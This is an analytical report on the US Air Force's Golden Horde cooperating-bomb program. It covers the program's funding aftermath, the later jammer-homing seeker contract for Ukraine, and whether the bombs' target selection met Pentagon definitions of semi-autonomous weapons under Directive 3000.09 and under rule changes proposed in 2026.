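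The fiscal 2024 budget documents supported Jobe's view. According to The War Zone, they described only a move to oversight by the Program Executive Officer for Weapons, who heads the Air Force's weapons acquisition office. That office had been the program's assigned partner since 2020, so the "transition" was a smaller step than the word might suggest. It put acquisition officials in charge of the work without committing them to buy anything.

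The most plausible reading is that the research program ended, its tools and software went to the weapons office, and the drone program got whatever lessons it could use. If so, Baldwin was too optimistic in May, or used "transition" loosely enough to include a change of office. A budget line for a cooperating weapon, with quantities and delivery dates, would have been much stronger evidence of success.

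### What the later budgets show

Golden Horde's spending after 2021 is difficult to separate from spending on the other Vanguard programs. For fiscal 2023, the Air Force requested $113 million for autonomous aircraft and "adaptive collaborative platforms". A budget official told reporters that much of it would go to Skyborg and Golden Horde, but DefenseScoop's account did not give each program's share.

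HigherGov's *Future AF Integrated Technology Demos*, a summary of the budget line that funds Vanguards, gives totals for the whole group. Spending fell from $135.9 million in fiscal 2021 to $103.9 million in 2022, then rose to $144.7 million in 2023 and $154.0 million in 2024. Congress provided $161.3 million for 2025, and the Air Force requested $268.8 million for 2026. The 2026 description covers automated refueling, electronic warfare, high-speed weapons and planning software, among other things. It also covers the move of the satellite navigation and rocket cargo efforts to the Space Force. It does not mention Golden Horde, so the growth in the budget line is not evidence of support for cooperating bombs. The omission is consistent with the program having moved to the weapons office or having ended.

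### The software and the jammer seeker

The best candidate for a software successor is Collaborative Tactical Autonomy for Networked Aircraft, which DIU's fiscal 2023 report lists among the projects that "transitioned" that year. Despite its name, the project was largely about weapons. Its algorithms were meant to command large numbers of long-range weapons and other air vehicles, and to react as conditions changed or as some were lost. This closely matches the Protovision request, and DIU praised EpiSci in its report for the same year, so the project probably funded the contests.

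DIU counts a project as transitioned when a successful prototype leads to a production or service contract with a government agency, so an agency seems to have paid for more work. That is a real result for a research program, but a service contract could be for further development, and DIU did not name a weapon that would carry the software.

SARA's jammer-homing seeker has the clearest later history. In 2024, the Air Force gave the company a $23.6 million contract to supply such seekers for Ukraine and fit them to the wing kits of JDAM-ERs, which are ordinary bombs with added guidance and folding wings. The War Zone's *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers* connected the purchase to Russian jamming, which had badly reduced the accuracy of Western GPS-guided weapons, and noted that SARA had supplied such a seeker for the December 2020 drop. The contract notice published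 by Defense Daily gave October 1, 2025 as the expected completion date.

The seeker predates Golden Horde. AFRL gave SARA $9.8 million in November 2014 to demonstrate one on the JDAM and the Small Diameter Bomb, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force to enable smart weapons to track and kill sources* (2014). The 2024 award was a "Phase III" contract under a federal small-business research program, meaning it followed from earlier work SARA had done with that program's funding. Golden Horde gave the seeker some flight experience and may have made the Air Force more confident in it.

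The Ukrainian purchase also left out Golden Horde's distinctive feature, cooperation between bombs. The notice covers seekers and their integration into wing kits but mentions no radio link between bombs or cooperation software. A bomb with such a seeker can attack a jammer by itself.

Similarly, a newer missile whose maker advertises cooperation in flight may not derive from Golden Horde. Plans for Gray Wolf included networked behaviors before Golden Horde began, and DARPA's CODE had already demonstrated cooperating drones, so a company could have taken the idea from either program or developed it independently. Proof of a link to Golden Horde would require a contract, a budget document or a statement from the developer that identifies the software, radio or seeker that carried over.

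## Did humans still choose the targets?

The Air Force called Golden Horde's bombs semi-autonomous, which in Pentagon policy means that a person selects what they attack. That was true when the bombs ranked targets from a preloaded list, and probably true when a ground station sent them a new one. It is harder to say whether a person selected the pop-up target of February 2021, because AFRL never explained what information about it planners had loaded into the bombs beforehand.

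### The Pentagon's definitions

The policy in force during the drops was the November 2012 version of Directive 3000.09. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

The Pentagon replaced that text in January 2023 with a new version of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Under the new version, a semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch noted that the revision removed the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of autonomous weapons. This makes little difference here because the directive defines an operator as a person.

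A "specific target group" means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. It does not mean a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. The 2023 revision seems to have added this explicit limit, so AFRL may have had more room for interpretation in 2021 than it would now.

The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to track and identify potential targets by itself, and to prioritize and home in on the ones an operator has selected. It does not list dividing selected targets among several bombs, but that is close to prioritizing them.

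The label also determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons, including autonomous versions of existing weapons, before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Golden Horde probably never got far enough to need this approval. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the directive does not restrict research, prototypes or experiments. AFRL could therefore have dropped the same twelve bombs under either label, and the senior officials had no reason to check which label was right.

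### AFRL's argument

AFRL gave two reasons for calling the bombs semi-autonomous. One, in the January 2021 announcement quoted by Breaking Defense, was that they "abide by pre-defined Rules of Engagement" and use only approved plays. Obeying rules does not make a weapon semi-autonomous under the directive. If a planner told a bomb to attack any radar it found in a certain valley, the bomb would be obeying a rule, but nobody would have selected the radar.

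AFRL gave a better reason in a fact sheet later that year. It said the bombs would attack only targets or specific target groups "previously selected by a human operator" during mission planning. On this account, people also approved the rules and plays, and the bombs chose only among the options they had been given. Warrior Maven quoted a description of these choices as "bounded decisions".

Other official descriptions seem to contradict this but are compatible with the directive, whose test is who selected the target, not whether anyone supervises the weapon on its way there. A caption from Air Force Materiel Command described the bombs as working together "autonomous of human intervention", and Sprague wrote that Golden Horde used "semi-autonomous capabilities to operate without human control".

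### Three ways a bomb could get its target

The drops included three situations in which a bomb's target was not simply the one it started with.

| Situation | Who selected the target | When | How specifically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking preloaded targets (December 2020) | A mission planner | Before takeoff | Individual targets, most likely by location |
| Attacking a pop-up target (February 2021) | A planner or the bombs | Before takeoff or in flight | Unknown |
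| Obeying a ground-station update (May 2021) | Presumably a person on the ground | In flight | One target, by coordinates |

Ranking preloaded targets fits the definition, because a person had accepted every target on the list and the directive expressly allows a weapon to prioritize them. But the planner no longer knew which of those targets the bombs would hit. If six bombs can each go to any of six listed targets, there are 6⁶, or 46,656, possible assignments, more than any planner will review. Every assignment sends bombs only to selected targets, but a planner who would accept one bomb on a building near a school might not accept six. The loaded rules could limit how many bombs go to each target, but AFRL did not say whether they did.

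The GPS jammer in that test is a less clear case. AFRL reported that the loaded rules ranked it below other targets, which suggests that the bombs might have attacked it if no higher-ranked target had been available. As with the pop-up target, the question is whether a person had selected that specific jammer or only jammers in general.

A person selected the pop-up target if engineers scripted it into the software before the flight, or if planners knew about a particular jammer and left the seeker to find its exact position. The directive treats a homing weapon that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will encounter only targets a person has selected.

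Planners may instead have authorized the bombs to attack any jammer inside a zone. People would then have chosen the type of target and the area, and the bombs would have selected the individual jammer. Under the 2023 text, this looks like an autonomous weapon. In 2020, Norma Taylor described a plan in which a weapon could switch targets if a more important one appeared inside its zone. Her description fits this possibility but does not prove it.

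The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and attack radars since the early 1990s, is a precedent for such a weapon. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A bomb cleared to attack any jammer in a zone would work much the same way, but it would search a smaller area for less time because it cannot circle and wait.

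A successful strike on a test range can't show which kind of permission the bombs had. Testers control what is transmitting there, so "this jammer" and "any jammer in the zone" may refer to the same object. In a war, a second jammer might be next to an apartment building or belong to friendly forces. There is no public information on whether planners loaded a location, a kind of signal or only a zone for the February test, or on what the bombs would have done if they had detected two jammers, so it is unclear which kind of permission they had.

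The ground-station update involved the latest and most specific target selection of the three. It also shows that AFRL's general claim was too narrow. Sprague mentions the update and then writes that the weapons attack only targets selected during mission planning. Both can be true only if the planners had already approved the new target. However, the directive does not require selection before launch, so a bomb that a person redirects in flight is still semi-autonomous.

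That conclusion assumes that a person chose the coordinates. The participants did not describe this step, but on a test range someone probably did. In a wartime network, targeting software might choose a target and send it to the bombs without anyone checking. The bombs would behave exactly as they did in May 2021, but no operator would have selected the target. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon should cover such software as well as the munition. This seems right for bombs that AFRL wanted to connect to a Pentagon-wide network.

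### Approval in flight or in advance

According to the account DSIAC published on December 31, 2019, human controllers would approve or reject changes of target during the flight. Surplus missiles would look through a list of alternative targets, work out which they could reach, and recommend one to the controllers.

By March 2021, AFRL was describing weapons that respond to changes "without real-time human intervention", and in September Sprague wrote that they could operate without direct human control. The evidence that AFRL removed a human check is weak. DSIAC was republishing an outside article, not a program document, and AFRL never announced that it had planned or dropped such a check. The article may have described an early idea, or its writer may have assumed that a person would be involved.

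Approving targets in flight requires a working radio link to someone who understands the situation, but one purpose of the program was to attack defended areas where an enemy would try to break such links. A glide bomb also loses height while it waits for an answer. A controller with only a few seconds to decide might approve almost everything.

A controller can use information that arrived after takeoff. If a column of refugees stopped beside an alternate target while the aircraft was on its way, the controller could reject that target. Bombs relying on a list from several hours earlier could still strike it unless someone sent an update.

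The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person put the alternate targets on its list, whether or not the weapon needs permission to switch to one of them.

### Whether it matters that the bombs did not use AI

In *Autonomous collaborative weapons*, written between the second and third drops, the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares criticized the program for making it less clear how much human control weapons need. The group was more worried about future systems than about the bombs AFRL had already dropped. Those systems might adapt their plays in ways that operators had not expected, and it was unclear how much control people would keep if weapons could change targets based on their own sensor data.

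Ploughshares also reported that AFRL had answered such concerns by saying that people set the targets, plays and rules in advance and that no AI or machine learning selected or changed the targets. Ploughshares paraphrased this answer without quoting a document. AFRL's fact sheet describes the playbook but does not mention machine learning. The closest statement from a named official came from Haase, who told Defense News that play-calling differed from AI making independent decisions.

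The reported answer is probably accurate, since it matches everything AFRL and GTRI published about how the bombs worked. But it concerns the method of choosing, and the critics were also asking who chose. Very simple machinery can select a target. The pressure plate in a land mine follows a completely fixed rule, and nobody decides which person or vehicle will set it off. (The directive excludes mines, so this is a comparison and not a legal argument.)

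Fixed rules specify how a bomb will respond to what it senses or receives, but not what it will sense. A planner who approves "attack a jammer in this zone if no higher-priority target is available" doesn't know which jammer the bomb will find, or whether an enemy has put a decoy there. The software also has to carry out the rules correctly. The bad software load of December 2020 was harmless on a test range, but it showed that a weapon can act differently from what people approved.

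Still, fixed rules have advantages for human control. A reviewer can read a play, see what triggers it and object before the mission. After an accident, investigators who have the recorded inputs can run the software again and find out why it chose as it did.

Learned behavior would weaken these advantages. Cohen (2020) reported in *Air Force Wants Help Teaching its Weapon Swarm How to ‘Think’* that AFRL was interested in making the swarm "smarter" before the first drop. Kevin O'Neal, whose branch flew the Colosseum's drones, later told The War Zone that some promising approaches to coordinating groups "leverage machine learning techniques". He also mentioned "exploring emergent behaviors", meaning group behavior that nobody programmed into any single member. O'Neal was describing drone research and did not say that AFRL would put learned software in a bomb.

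If AFRL used software that learns, whether people still chose the targets would depend largely on what the software had learned to do. If it had learned only how to divide a fixed list of targets among the bombs, people would still choose the targets, although the software's assignments would be harder to predict. Software that had learned to recognize launchers in camera images would be deciding what counts as a target. Reviewers could not read its conditions the way they can read the conditions in a play. They would have to judge it mainly by its performance in tests, and an enemy would try to create situations that the tests had left out. The 2023 directive requires testing for "unanticipated emergent behavior" but doesn't specify what result counts as passing.

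### Judgment before launch

Horowitz defends weapons like these by arguing that human judgment does not have to continue until impact. A commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches the weapon, and both remain responsible for the result. He imagines a future missile that uses AI to find its target and that nobody can overrule after launch. In his view, accountable people would still have decided to use force, just as they do with today's AIM-120 air-to-air missile, and the only difference would be a smarter seeker. He also points out that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which people can exercise beforehand, rather than a "human in the loop".

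It would be odd to object to a cooperating bomb just because no one was steering it, since an ordinary Small Diameter Bomb also flies to its target unsupervised. In one respect the modified bomb gave people more control, because a ground station could redirect it.

The person who releases an ordinary SDB, however, knows where it is supposed to land, while the person who releases the cooperating version knows only a set of places where it might land. The loss of control is modest if the set is a short list of targets that someone has checked, and much larger if it is every jammer in a zone. Horowitz would probably accept some weapons of the second kind too, since he argues that autonomous weapons can be lawful and useful. But that is a reason to approve them as autonomous weapons after a review, not to classify them as semi-autonomous.

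Critics reply that judgment made in advance can go out of date, and that the Pentagon has not defined how much judgment is enough. Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. It prefers the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz rejects that phrase because it implies more supervision than existing precision weapons receive. They therefore disagree partly about whether existing weapons set an acceptable standard.

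Just Security gave an example of how a target group can be stretched. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, which seems to qualify as a specific target group, and a brigade launches a drone swarm against it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Just Security thought that letting the drones hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the link to the original human decision, and that the directive does not settle whether this is allowed.

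The group can quickly become hard to identify. A tank moving at 30 kilometers per hour can travel 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, so tanks that scatter in all directions could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometers (π × 10²). If other tanks are in that area, a camera will have difficulty telling which ones the brigade meant, so weapons instructed to attack the formation would, in practice, attack whatever tanks they found.

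Golden Horde's bombs could not have searched for the tanks, because their seekers detected only jammers. Without an update on the tanks' location, they would have hit the ground where the tanks had been. Their poor sensing wasted munitions, but it also kept them close to what a person had selected. A successor with a camera would be better at hitting moving targets, but also much more likely to hit something no person had selected.

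### Changes to the rules in 2026

According to CSIS, President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it. For weapons like Golden Horde's, the most useful change would be a clearer limit on target groups, including how long a selection remains valid and what happens when the group breaks up. Just Security asked for this kind of clarification.

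The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more specific requirements that same month in its draft of the annual defense policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), people would have to be able to supervise the systems covered by the bill, intervene in their operation, or shut them down. The systems would also need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and the military would have to keep records of target selection data and logic.

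These requirements would be difficult for a small glide bomb to meet. The May 2021 test showed that a ground station could redirect the bombs, but AFRL did not report a command to call off an attack, and jamming could block such a command. A person could not fly the bomb manually without a new control link. The record of its decisions would be lost on impact unless the bomb transmitted it first. The proposal is stricter than Horowitz's standard, which allows missiles that no one can recall. It was a committee draft with no legal force, and the final definitions would determine whether it covered a semi-autonomous bomb with fixed plays.

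International rules on autonomous weapons are further off. On November 21, 2026, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to hold talks on developing new rules within two years. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement didn't settle whether the rules would be binding. Three days earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

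If negotiators adopt definitions like the Pentagon's, a bomb that chooses among preselected targets will probably fall outside any limits on autonomous weapons. A test based on meaningful human control could cover more weapons, especially bombs allowed to attack any jammer they find. The negotiators would then have to decide how precisely a person must identify a target before launch. AFRL left that detail out of its account of the February 2021 drop.
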